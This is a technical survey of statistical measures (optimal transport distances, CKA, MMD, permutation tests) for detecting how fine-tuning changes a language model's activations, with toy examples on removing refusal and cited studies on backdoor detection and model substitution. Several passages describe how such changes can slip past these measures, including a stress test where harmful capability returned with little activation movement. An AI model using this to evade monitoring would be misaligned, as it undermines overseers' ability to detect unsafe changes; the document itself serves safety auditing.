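The Sinkhorn algorithm adds a penalty, ε Σ πᵢⱼ log πᵢⱼ, to the transport cost, which favours plans that spread each weight over many destinations. It starts from a table with entries exp(−‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²/ε) and alternately rescales the rows and the columns until both have the right sums. Each pass takes about N² steps, and Seyedi and colleagues cite tests in which the method ran up to 100 times faster than exact solvers. A smaller ε gives a more accurate answer but needs more passes.

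Entropic regularization blurs the transport plan and gives even two identical clouds a positive transport cost. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half the cost of transporting each cloud to itself. As ε grows, each point's weight spreads across the whole of the other cloud, and with squared distances the divergence approaches the squared distance between the two means. A study with a large ε may therefore measure little more than the mean shift.

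Sliced transport projects both clouds onto a random line, matches the projected points in order, and averages the squared distances between matched projections over many lines. Sorting takes about N log N steps per line. The average squared distance, multiplied by the number of dimensions, is a lower bound on W₂², and it is exact for a pure shift or a uniform scaling. With 2,000 random lines, the random error for a pure shift is about 3%. The main drawback is that each line has its own matching, so there is no single transport plan to inspect.

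### Why separate samples mislead

Two samples of prompts produce different activations even in the same model, so W₂ between the two sets of activations is positive. This sampling error shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions. In 16 dimensions, halving it takes 65,536 times as many prompts.

With as many dimensions as a language model's activations have, the sampling error in W₂ can exceed the difference a researcher hopes to measure. If activations are Gaussian with unit variance in each of 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation has length 64, but two independent ones are about 90 apart. Between two samples of 1,000, even the closest pairs are more than 85 apart. The estimated W₂ is therefore above 85, although the true distance is zero because both samples come from the same distribution. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions,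 which reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

Sampling error depends much less on dimension for sliced distances than for Wasserstein distances. *Measure Neural Mappings* (Baptista, Calvello and colleagues, 2026) measured both in experiments with 1 to 10 dimensions. Wasserstein error fell at close to the slow theoretical rate, while sliced error fell at close to n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size, in every dimension tested.

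A shared probe set removes the false distance, because an unchanged model produces the same cloud twice and W₂ is exactly zero. W₂ is still biased when the points are sparse, because they have no close neighbours to change places with. If fine-tuning rotates every activation in the Gaussian example by 30 degrees, the distribution stays the same and the true W₂ is zero. But each activation moves only about 33 units, less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, so the optimal matching pairs it with its own rotated copy, and W₂ computed on 1,000 shared prompts is also about 33. A small gap between W₂ and displacement can therefore mean either that no activations changed places or that the probe set was too small to show that they did.

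### A test on the layers of two Pythia models

*Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (Quemy, 2026) treated these problems more carefully than most. It compared successive layers within a model, rather than a base model with its fine-tuned version, to test whether each layer moves its cloud of token states as efficiently as possible. The models were Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, small open language models with 12 and 24 layers. Each point in the main analysis was the average state of one token type across a corpus.

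For each pair of layers, Quemy reduced the activations to 16 dimensions, drew 4,000 tokens from one layer and an independent 4,000 from the next, and computed the optimal matching exactly. To estimate the sampling error, Quemy computed the transport cost between two independent samples of the same layer, then subtracted it from the cost between the two layers. If the error exceeded 30% of that cost, Quemy reported no result. Quemy also ran the procedure on moves known to be optimal, such as a pure shift, to show what a perfect score would look like.

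Quemy also separated the shift common to all tokens from token-specific moves. The common shift was often larger. In the full 768-dimensional space of the smaller model, its transport cost was 0.3 to 2.5 times that of the token-specific moves at the first eleven transitions and 84 times at the last. Because a common shift is always optimal, including it would have made almost any layer look efficient.

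With the shift removed, only four of the smaller model's twelve transitions and five of the larger model's twenty-four were measurable. In the middle of the smaller model, the sampling error reached nearly three times the transport cost of the token-specific moves. At the measurable transitions, the transport cost was optimal to within the method's precision, except at the smaller model's last transition, where it was 14–27% higher than necessary.

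Quemy then checked whether tokens went to the destinations the optimal plan assigned them. In the smaller model, the rank correlation between actual and optimal moves was 0.41 at the first transition and 0.89 at the last. In the larger model, it was 0.50 and 0.88. An untrained copy of the smaller model had a correlation of 0.64 at the last transition, so training accounts for only part of the agreement.

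For fine-tuning research, the method matters more than the finding. A brief fine-tune may well shift activations less than a whole layer does, so comparing separate samples would probably not detect the shift.

### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

W₂ requires the two models to have common axes. Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance does not, because it compares distances within one cloud to distances within the other:

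GW² = min over π of Σ (d(xᵢ, xₖ) − d(yⱼ, yₗ))² πᵢⱼπₖₗ

The sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Shifts and rotations don't change it, and neither does rescaling if the researcher first divides each cloud's distances by their mean. CKA has the same invariances. GW also works for models of different widths, but it is much harder to compute. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general, and practical solvers can stop at a plan that is only locally best, so Seyedi and colleagues recommend starting from several different plans.

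GW and CKA have more in common than their invariances. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) shows that finding the re-pairing of inputs that maximises CKA is essentially a GW problem. If each prompt is instead paired with itself, the mismatch between the two models' Gram matrices is an upper bound on GW. *Preserve and Sculpt* (2025) proves this bound for features before and after fine-tuning, using cosine distance.

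That makes GW a poor choice for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, where the pairing is known. GW is zero for the shift, the swap and the sign reversal in the earlier toy example. A version for centred Gaussians, which uses inner products instead of distances, depends only on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices. This version would also be zero in the eleven-component example, where fine-tuning replaced ten components with unrelated patterns of the same variance.

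GW and CKA often agree, but not always. Because GW is a distance and CKA a similarity, a negative correlation between them means agreement. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, ran a pilot on 256 passages, comparing every pair of layers within each of three models. The rank correlation between GW and CKA was −0.86 in Pythia-410M, −0.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.47 in OLMo-2-7B. Dandapanthula and colleagues compared BERT with 23 smaller models distilled from it, using a Gaussian version of GW that keeps the mean and the scale. Its correlation with CKA was −0.50 on product reviews and −0.20 on news articles, the latter not statistically significant. Neither study compared a model with its fine-tuned version.

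Transport can also match whole networks. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) matches neurons by their activity across 2,552 prompts, then uses the transport cost of those matches to couple the layers of two models. It scores the result by how well recombining one model's activity reproduces the other's on held-out prompts. For Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, the average correlation was 0.558, compared with 0.505 when each layer was matched independently. Pairing the layers at random still gave 0.510, so most of the score came from matching neurons. The method is useful for models of different depths, but a base model and its fine-tuned version already have corresponding layers.

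### How much work compares base and fine-tuned activations

Very little work uses optimal transport distances to measure what fine-tuning changed. Most direct uses are penalties that keep a model close to its starting point during training, not measurements of a finished model. *AEGIS* (2026) applies the Gaussian formula, simplified to ignore correlations between coordinates, at every layer of a robot-control model while fine-tuning it. *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) uses a Sinkhorn divergence between the last-layer activations of a one-billion-parameter language model with its adapter switched on and off. It reports better scores on two benchmarks, but the training method had several other new components, so the gains can't be credited to transport.

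Other studies apply optimal transport to related comparisons. *Efficient Multi-Task Inferencing* (2025) uses GW to compare several fine-tuned models and decide which to merge. *TopoTuner* (2026) compares weights before and after fine-tuning, using a topological summary of each matrix. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares embeddings of models' written responses and finds that GW and paired distances rank the differences between models similarly.

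Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) come closest to a safety test in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*. They looked for backdoors in fine-tuned classifiers by comparing histograms of each layer's activation values before and after an update. They first repeated harmless fine-tuning many times to learn how much the histograms normally change, then flagged updates that fell outside that range. The method used only inputs without the trigger, and its accuracy averaged 0.95 across four datasets. However, a histogram of single values is much cruder than a distribution of vectors, and the classifiers were not language models.

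Studies of how fine-tuning changes language models tend to use simpler measures. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses cosine similarity, CKA and the mean shift. No published study appears to have tested whether W₂ between base and fine-tuned activations rises when a language model loses refusal, becomes broadly misaligned or acquires a backdoor. Such a study would also need to report the root-mean-square displacement, so that readers could tell whether the transport calculation added anything.

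## How do MMD and other two-sample tests decide whether anything changed?

A two-sample test takes two sets of points and returns a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. The test needs a distance that varies little from sample to sample, so W₂ is a poor choice in high dimensions, where its sampling error is large. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues proved in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) that if the kernel is bounded, the error in MMD shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension, where n is the sample size.

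### From a kernel to a distance

A kernel k(x, y) scores the similarity of two activations. Every valid kernel corresponds to a feature map φ, a fixed rule that turns an activation into a list of features (sometimes an infinite one), so that k(x, y) is the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y). MMD averages the features over each cloud and measures the distance between the two averages. Expanding the square leaves only kernel values, so nobody has to compute the features:

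MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the base cloud, and y and y′ are independent draws from the fine-tuned one. The distance is large when points resemble others in their own cloud more than points in the other cloud. With N activations from each model, the estimate is

MMD²ᵤ = Σᵢ≠ⱼ [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ)] / (N(N − 1))

The sum leaves out the terms where i = j because each point is perfectly similar to itself, and including those terms would inflate the result. The estimate is unbiased for independent samples, so it can be slightly negative. An unchanged model scores exactly zero on a shared probe set.

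Suppose half of a one-dimensional layer's activations are at −1 and half are at 1, and fine-tuning moves them to −3 and 3. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/4), the average similarity is 0.684 within the base activations, 0.500 within the fine-tuned activations and 0.193 between the two sets. MMD² is 0.684 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.193, or about 0.80.

### Which differences a kernel registers

The linear kernel is the ordinary dot product, so its features are the activations themselves. MMD is then the length of the shift in the mean activation. In the example above it is zero, because both clouds have mean 0. A polynomial kernel of degree two adds the products of pairs of coordinates, so MMD also detects changes in variance and correlation. But Gretton and colleagues point out that this kernel cannot separate two distributions with the same mean and variance and different kurtosis (heaviness of the tails).

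A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), and the Laplace kernel are both characteristic, so with unlimited data, MMD with either kernel would detect any difference between the distributions. But because MMD is an unpaired comparison, it would not detect prompts swapping positions if the overall distribution stayed the same.

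The witness function shows where the clouds differ:

f(t) = E k(x, t) − E k(y, t)

The witness function is positive where base activations are more common and negative where fine-tuned ones are. In the example, it averages 0.49 at the old positions and −0.31 at the new ones, and the difference, 0.80, equals MMD². Gretton and colleagues illustrate the function with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution of equal mean and variance. Its sign changes between the centre and the shoulders, and again between the shoulders and the tails, depending on which density is higher. An auditor could sort the fine-tuned activations by their witness values and read the prompts at the negative end, where the base model seldom produced activations.

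This ranking can be useful even when the overall distance is tiny. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) considers a cloud in which only a share ε of the points come from a new distribution. MMD² is proportional to ε², while the witness is proportional to ε. If 1% of activations are affected, MMD² is one ten-thousandth as large as if all of them were, and the witness is one hundredth as large.

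### Bandwidth and dimension

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD depends on the bandwidth, σ. MMD approaches zero when σ is close to zero, because each activation is similar only to itself, and when σ is very large, because all activations look alike. Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, a rule now known as the median heuristic. They describe it as a compromise between these extremes and leave open which σ is best.

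A bandwidth that is too wide also changes what the test measures. When σ is much larger than the distances between points, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ², and substituting this into the definition gives

MMD² ≈ ‖mean shift‖² / σ²

So a very wide Gaussian kernel acts like a linear one, although it is still characteristic.

Something similar happens in high dimensions even with the median heuristic. In the earlier example of 4,096 independent dimensions with unit variance, nearly all pairs are about 90 apart, so σ is about 90 and the kernel is almost linear in squared distance over the range that occurs. Shifting the mean by 1 along a single direction gives an MMD² of about 7 × 10⁻⁵. Doubling the standard deviation along that direction gives about 6 × 10⁻⁸, or 1,200 times less. With two independent samples of 1,000 prompts, the sampling error is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the test would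 easily detect the shift but almost never the change in spread. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the contrast should be less extreme.

High dimension matters less when the change affects many coordinates. Gretton and colleagues compared Gaussian samples of 250 points in up to 2,500 dimensions. In the highest dimensions, the best MMD test detected differences in the mean more often than the other tests did, and it was a close second at detecting changes in variance that affected every dimension. On gene-expression data with 12,600 dimensions and samples of only 25, it failed to detect the difference between healthy and tumour tissue in 1% of trials.

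They also show that no two-sample test is guaranteed to find every difference with a fixed number of samples. If we draw m² points from a distribution p and let q be the distribution that picks one of those points at random, a sample of m points from q has more than a 60% chance of containing no repeats. A sample without repeats is also a valid sample from p.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found a practical case of this weakness in image classifiers. They compared the features of ordinary images with those of adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. The adversarial features had clearly different variance, yet the MMD values for ordinary and adversarial batches overlapped heavily. The test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20.

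### Energy distance, classifiers and learned kernels

Energy distance uses ordinary distances in place of a kernel:

2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) writes energy distance and MMD² as a single formula, since replacing distance with similarity and flipping the signs turns energy distance into MMD². Energy distance has no bandwidth to choose, and it is zero only when the distributions match. For one cloud at ±1 and another at ±3, it is 6 − 1 − 3 = 2. Its witness function, E‖y − t‖ − E‖x − t‖, shows where the distributions differ, as MMD's does.

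A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell base activations from fine-tuned ones, then measures its accuracy on held-out activations. If the two distributions are the same, accuracy should be about 50%. The classifier's scores show which activations look most typical of each model, and the weights of a linear classifier give a direction that separates the two distributions. When both models are run on the same prompts, the two activations for each prompt must go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier can learn to label a prompt's activation as "base" during training and then mislabel the fine-tuned activation for that prompt during testing.

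A researcher can tune the kernel to make the two samples as distinguishable as possible instead of training a classifier. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) treats classifier tests as essentially a special case of this approach and reports that kernels built from deep networks tend to work better. Tuning and testing on the same data would produce far too many false alarms, so this method also requires splitting the data. If the probe set is small, the split may leave too few examples to find a good kernel.

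*A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) makes fuller use of the training half by learning the witness function on it. The method then tests only whether the function's average differs between the two samples in the other half. This test matched or exceeded the power of MMD. The learned witness also indicates where the samples differ, though the training data limit how reliably it does so.

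### A permutation test on six prompts

None of these distances comes with a natural threshold. A permutation test supplies one by relabelling the data at random and seeing how large the distance gets. Suppose one coordinate takes these values on six prompts:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 12 | 21 | 33 | 42 | 51 |
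| Displacement | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The standard version, pooled shuffling, has four steps:

1. Compute the distance for the real labels. With a linear kernel this is the difference between the two means, 10/6 or about 1.67.
2. Put all twelve values in one pool and deal them at random into two groups of six.
3. Compute the distance between the new groups.
4. Repeat B times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

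The p-value is (1 + count)/(B + 1). The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that without it, p could be zero by chance, and the test would lose its guarantee on false alarms.

We can split twelve values into two groups of six in only 924 ways, so we can check every one. In 806 of them the means differ by at least 1.67, which gives p = 0.87. The test therefore doesn't detect a change, even though every prompt's value moved in the same direction.

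The shuffling causes this fault. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) bases the pooled procedure on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the pooled sample is equally likely if the two distributions are the same. Activations from a shared probe set aren't exchangeable in this way, because the real labelling always puts one copy of each prompt in each group, while a random split often puts both copies of prompt F in one group and both copies of prompt A in the other. The shuffled distances then mostly reflect differences between prompts, which are much larger than the effect of fine-tuning.

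The remedy is to swap labels only within each pair. For each prompt, the researcher randomly decides whether to swap the labels of its two activations, and then recomputes the distance. Six prompts give 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of swaps, and only two of them (no swaps and all swaps) give a distance of at least 1.67, so p = 2/64, or about 0.03.

For a difference in means, a swap reverses the sign of that prompt's displacement. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare layers of a language model and notes that flipping signs preserves the dependence between repeated measurements. The idea goes back to Ronald Fisher, who applied it to Charles Darwin's paired measurements of maize plants. *Multiple testing* (2026) works through this example, where all 15 pairs give 32,768 sign patterns.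 *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that a two-sided sign-flip test on N pairs can't give a p-value below 2/2ᴺ, so five prompts can't reach 0.05, however large the change.

With whole activations, each prompt's displacement vector gets a single sign, which preserves the correlations between coordinates. Several tokens from one prompt should share a sign because they aren't independent. The test assumes that displacements are symmetric around zero when there is no systematic change. *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests* (2026) warns that equal means don't guarantee symmetry. If 99 prompts move by −0.1 and one moves by +9.9, the mean shift is zero but the displacements are far from symmetric.

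At least one study of fine-tuning follows these rules. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 random sign flips for its paired measurements and pools the data only where no natural pairing exists.

### Tests on activations

No published study appears to have applied MMD directly to a language model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The nearest work compares one network's activations on two versions of the same inputs. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks to read handwritten digits, three in the ordinary way and 45 on images altered by one of three kinds of attack. The researchers then ran clean and altered versions of 1,000 test images through each network and reduced the last hidden layer's 64 dimensions to three. They computed MMD on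 the resulting points, using the median heuristic and 1,000 permutations, along with the average displacement.

Activations moved most in the networks that lost the least accuracy under the attack they had trained on. At the strongest setting, activations in these networks moved by an average of 0.233 times the typical distance between clean images, and only 30% of altered images still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours. MMD followed a similar pattern.

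Ismalej and colleagues read a p-value near 1 as a sign that the attack left the representation essentially unchanged. A high p-value doesn't show that, because the six-prompt example gave 0.87 even though every prompt had moved. Their three-dimensional map also linked each clean image to its altered copy, which may have drawn the two sets of points together before the test. The displacement figures are easier to trust than the p-value.

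A second line of work tries to attribute a detected change to particular coordinates. In *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026) study measurements over time, such as readings from a network of sensors. After an algorithm estimates when the readings changed, their method tests whether the change occurred in the first of two predefined blocks of sensors, the second, or both. They use only two blocks because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

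In the attribution step, an ordinary two-sample test would give too many false alarms, because the same data have already determined where to split the series. One remedy is to repeat the test over a grid of possible change times, and another is to hold back part of the data for this step. The same problem arises when someone picks the layer or coordinates that moved most and then tests them on the same prompts. Choosing them on one half of the probe set and testing them on the other half avoids this. A study that tests every layer also has to correct for the number of tests.

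### Tests on what a model writes

Two-sample tests have been used longer on model outputs, where users want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected several completions of each prompt from a reference model and from the service under test. Their kernel counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. A test with this kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, not how tokens combine, so the kernel isn't characteristic. But for most kinds of alteration, it needed fewer samples to detect the change than the characteristic kernels they tried.

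With 25 prompts and an average of 10 completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, but power varied a lot. The test always detected one form of 8-bit compression in Llama-3 70B but detected it only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services as different from the weights Meta had released.

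The same study also used MMD to measure how large a difference was. One company's version of Llama-3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the official weights, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. On a coding benchmark, MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps, partly because two models can both fail while writing very different wrong answers. A later paper, *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, used MMD to compare the response tokens of 32 models on each prompt. These distances had a rank correlation of 0.98 with simple distances between paired response embeddings, so the kernel added little to the ranking.

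*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three resellers of well-known models and found that it broadly supported the results of a separate fingerprinting method. The paper cautions that a service that passes has matched the official model only on the prompts tested.

A rejection is also ambiguous, because a model's outputs can change while its weights stay the same. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five models fixed and added three system prompts (hidden instructions placed before the user's text). The test of Gao and colleagues rejected in 10 of the 15 combinations, including three in which the added prompt was a single space. The outputs had changed, so these rejections are false alarms only if the goal is to detect changes in the weights.

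AgentProv compares which tools models choose when several would do the job, such as three different calendar programs. Its kernel is 1 when two choices are identical and come from the same task, and 0 otherwise, so MMD² is the squared distance between two tables of frequencies. The permutation test shuffles labels only within each task because choices in different tasks aren't comparable. MMD² is a sum over tasks, so its largest terms show which tasks the two models differ on most.

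With 20 tasks and 50 samples of each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms when comparing each of the 36 models with itself. It found a difference for only one of the 15 system-prompt combinations. But a provider could escape detection by mixing models. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o, the test caught the substitution if 40% of requests still went to GPT-4o, but not if half did. Wang and colleagues say that even a detected difference doesn't prove substitution, because the way a company serves a model can also change which tools it chooses.

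### When "no difference" is already known to be false

The null hypothesis of no difference is almost always false for a fine-tuned model, because training has changed its weights. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code with a very small learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), their test detected the change more than half the time from continuations of Wikipedia text. With paired activations, a single displacement larger than rounding error is enough to show that the model changed.

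Pair-swapping tests something slightly different, namely whether displacements have a consistent pattern that would recur on new prompts of the same kind. Its p-value still depends heavily on the size of the probe set. If the mean shift along some direction is δ and displacements vary around it with standard deviation s, then with N prompts the mean shift lies √N · δ/s standard errors from zero. For δ = 0.02s, this is 0.2 with 100 prompts, 2 with 10,000 and 20 with a million, so the p-value goes from unremarkable to extremely small even though the model is the same.

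The conclusion therefore has to rest on the size of the change. When the data can be rearranged in only a few ways, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* sets a minimum effect size in advance and uses the permutation test only as supporting evidence. The same rule would also make sense for large probe sets, because they make trivial effects statistically significant.

Another option is an equivalence test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis. Its null is that the change is larger than some margin, so rejecting it is evidence that the change is smaller. *Testing for equivalence* (2018) gives a permutation version that combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the permitted range. A developer could use such a test to support a claim that an update left refusal-related activations nearly unchanged, which a large p-value from an ordinary test can't do.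 The developer has to set the margin separately, for example by measuring how far harmless fine-tunes move the same activations.

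## How do the measures score the same change?

Each toy example so far has illustrated one measure or one weakness. We can compare the measures by using each one to score the same four edits to an imaginary layer.

The layer has eleven coordinates. Ten describe the content of the prompt and are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The eleventh, the refusal coordinate, equals 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on all others. Harmful prompts make up 10% of the probe set, and their content coordinates have the same distribution as those of the other prompts. The refusal coordinate therefore has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, less than 1% of the total. Suppose the model refuses whenever this coordinate is 1.

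- Edit A adds the same vector, of length 1, to every activation, along one of the content coordinates.
- Edit B rotates the content by 90° in five planes. It turns the first two coordinates (x, y) into (−y, x) and does the same to the other four pairs.
- Edit C sets the refusal coordinate to 0 on every prompt, so the model stops refusing.
- Edit D moves refusal from the harmful prompts to an equally large set of harmless ones, chosen without regard to content.

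Only C and D affect refusal. Except where a number of prompts is given, the figures below assume an unlimited supply.

### Scores over the whole probe set

CKA is exactly 1 for A and B, since it ignores shifts and rotations. For edit C, each content coordinate adds 1 to the numerator, and the refusal coordinate adds nothing because it no longer varies:

CKA = 10 / √((10 + 0.09²) · 10) = 0.9996

In edit D, no prompt has a refusal value of 1 both before and after, so the covariance between the old and new values is 0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01:

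CKA = (10 + 0.01²) / (10 + 0.09²) = 0.9992

The squared Procrustes distance, on centred and scaled activations, is 0.009 for C and 0.016 for D, out of a maximum of 2. The mean squared correlation from CCA, which weights all coordinates equally, is 0.91 for both.

The Wasserstein distance W₂ is 1 for A. For C, a tenth of the points have to move by 1, so W₂ is √0.1, about 0.316. For B, W₂ is 0 because rotating a round Gaussian cloud gives the same cloud. It is also 0 for D, because a tenth of the points still have a refusal value of 1 and their content has the same distribution as before.

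MMD is 0 for B and D with any kernel, for the same reason. MMD is 0.17 for A and 0.018 for C with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is 4.34, the median distance between base activations. The best possible classifier could tell base activations from fine-tuned ones with 69% accuracy for A and 55% for C, but could do no better than chance for B and D.

The root-mean-square displacement is above zero for all four edits. In edit B, each plane contributes an average squared displacement of 4, which gives √20, or 4.47. In edit D, 20% of prompts move by 1, which gives √0.2, or 0.447. But the edits that affect refusal have the smallest displacements, which can also happen in real models. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes a stress test that trained a model on harmful examples while penalising changes in its activations. The model regained harmful capabilities with less movement than a benign fine-tune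 caused.

### Scores on harmful prompts alone

C and D both lower the refusal coordinate from 1 to 0 on every harmful prompt. Within this group, W₂ is now 1 and MMD rises tenfold to 0.18, but CKA goes from nearly 1 to exactly 1 because the shift is the same for every prompt.

The harmless prompts distinguish C from D. Edit C leaves them alone, while edit D moves one in nine of them.

| Edit | Prompts | CKA | Procrustes² | W₂ | MMD | Mean shift | RMS displacement |
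|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: add a constant | all | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| B: rotate content | all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.47 |
| C: remove refusal | all | 0.9996 | 0.009 | 0.316 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 0.316 |
| C | harmful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| C | harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: reassign refusal | all | 0.9992 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.447 |
| D | harmful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
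| D | harmless | 0.9995 | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.020 | 0.111 | 0.333 |

A conditional comparison also needs far fewer prompts. For edit C, MMD² is 0.00032 over the whole probe set. With two independent samples of 1,000 prompts, the sampling error is about 0.00027, so a test would usually miss the change. On harmful prompts alone, MMD² is 0.032. With two independent samples of 100 harmful prompts, the sampling error is about 0.0027, so a test would almost always detect the change.

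Harmless prompts are still necessary as a control, because real fine-tuning is likely to combine several such edits. If A and C happen together, W₂ over the whole probe set is 1.05, barely more than the 1 that A causes alone, but it is 1.41 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones. If B and C happen together, the root-mean-square displacement is only slightly larger on harmful prompts (4.58) than on harmless ones (4.47). The mean shift shows the difference much more clearly, at 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, because the rotation averages out.

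In this example, the choice of prompts often matters more than the choice of distance. Over the whole probe set, W₂ and MMD miss the reassignment in D, and CKA barely changes with the loss of refusal in C. When harmful prompts are measured separately, W₂, MMD and the mean shift all detect both edits. CKA still doesn't, because separating the prompts doesn't help a measure that ignores the relevant kind of change.

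### What depends on the simplified setup

CKA stays near 1 for edit C only because refusal varies so little compared with content. If the refusal coordinate were 5 instead of 1 on harmful prompts, CKA would be 0.81. This is consistent with Davari and colleagues' finding that CKA can collapse when some of the rows shift far enough. The mix of prompts also affects the scores. If half the probe set were harmful, W₂ for edit C would be 0.71 instead of 0.316, even though the model had changed in the same way.

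The zeros for edit D require harmful and harmless prompts to have the same distribution of content. Real harmful requests have their own topics and vocabulary, so moving refusal to harmless prompts would create combinations of content and refusal that were rare in the base model. W₂ and MMD with a Gaussian kernel would then both be above zero.

The zeros for W₂ also require an enormous probe set. With 1,000 shared prompts, W₂ for edit D would almost exactly equal the displacement, 0.447. Exchanging the destinations of a harmful prompt and a newly refused one lowers the mean squared distance only if their contents are less than 1 unit apart, which almost never happens in ten dimensions. For edit B, W₂ would be roughly 2 or more. A study of ordinary size might therefore detect a reassignment with W₂, but only because there were too few points for a closer pairing to exist. MMD for edit D would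 stay close to zero.

Setting refusal to 0 is a simplification. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) converts the activations at each layer into next-token scores and finds that, after benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rises through the middle and late layers, but a compliance signal rises earlier and higher. In the example, this would mean adding a compliance coordinate instead of removing the refusal one. The distances would change in much the same way, but a researcher who tracked only the refusal coordinate could conclude that nothing was wrong.

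### Conditional comparisons in real models

CKA is exactly 1 within the harmful group only if every harmful prompt moves by the same vector, but in real models the movement varies between prompts. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning, none of them harmful. After fine-tuning, the 3B model fulfilled 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25%, up from 13%. The researchers computed CKA between the base and fine-tuned models separately on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

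At layer 23 of the 3B model, CKA was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones, so its distance from 1 was 2.27 times as large on the harmful prompts. In the 7B model, this ratio peaked at 1.50 and fell below 1 in the last seven layers. Conditional CKA, computed separately for each type of prompt, can therefore detect a difference between them, because it responds to the part of the shift that varies from prompt to prompt.

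That doesn't make the ratio a measure of lost refusal. At layer 6 of the 3B model, the ratio was 2.21, almost as high as the peak, but CKA was above 0.97 on both sets of prompts, and Zhu and colleagues dismiss the ratio there as noise. The harmful prompts may also resemble one another more than the harmless ones do, and the same movement would then lower their CKA more. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned some models that did not become more willing to fulfil harmful requests. These would have been useful controls, but the CKA profiles cover only the two models that did become more willing.

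Researchers can also divide the inputs by whether the model's answers changed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on corrupted data. In one experiment, Qwen2-0.5B was trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, with 40% of the labels flipped in the corrupted data. At the final layer, CKA between the clean and corrupted models was 0.260 on reviews where their predictions differed and 0.612 where they agreed. Clean models trained with different random seeds scored at least 0.890, so the geometry had changed considerably even where the predictions had not. For Llama-2 on question answering, however, CKA was slightly higher on the inputs whose answers changed. This split can help explain a change in behaviour, but it can't give early warning of one, because the researcher must first compare the answers.

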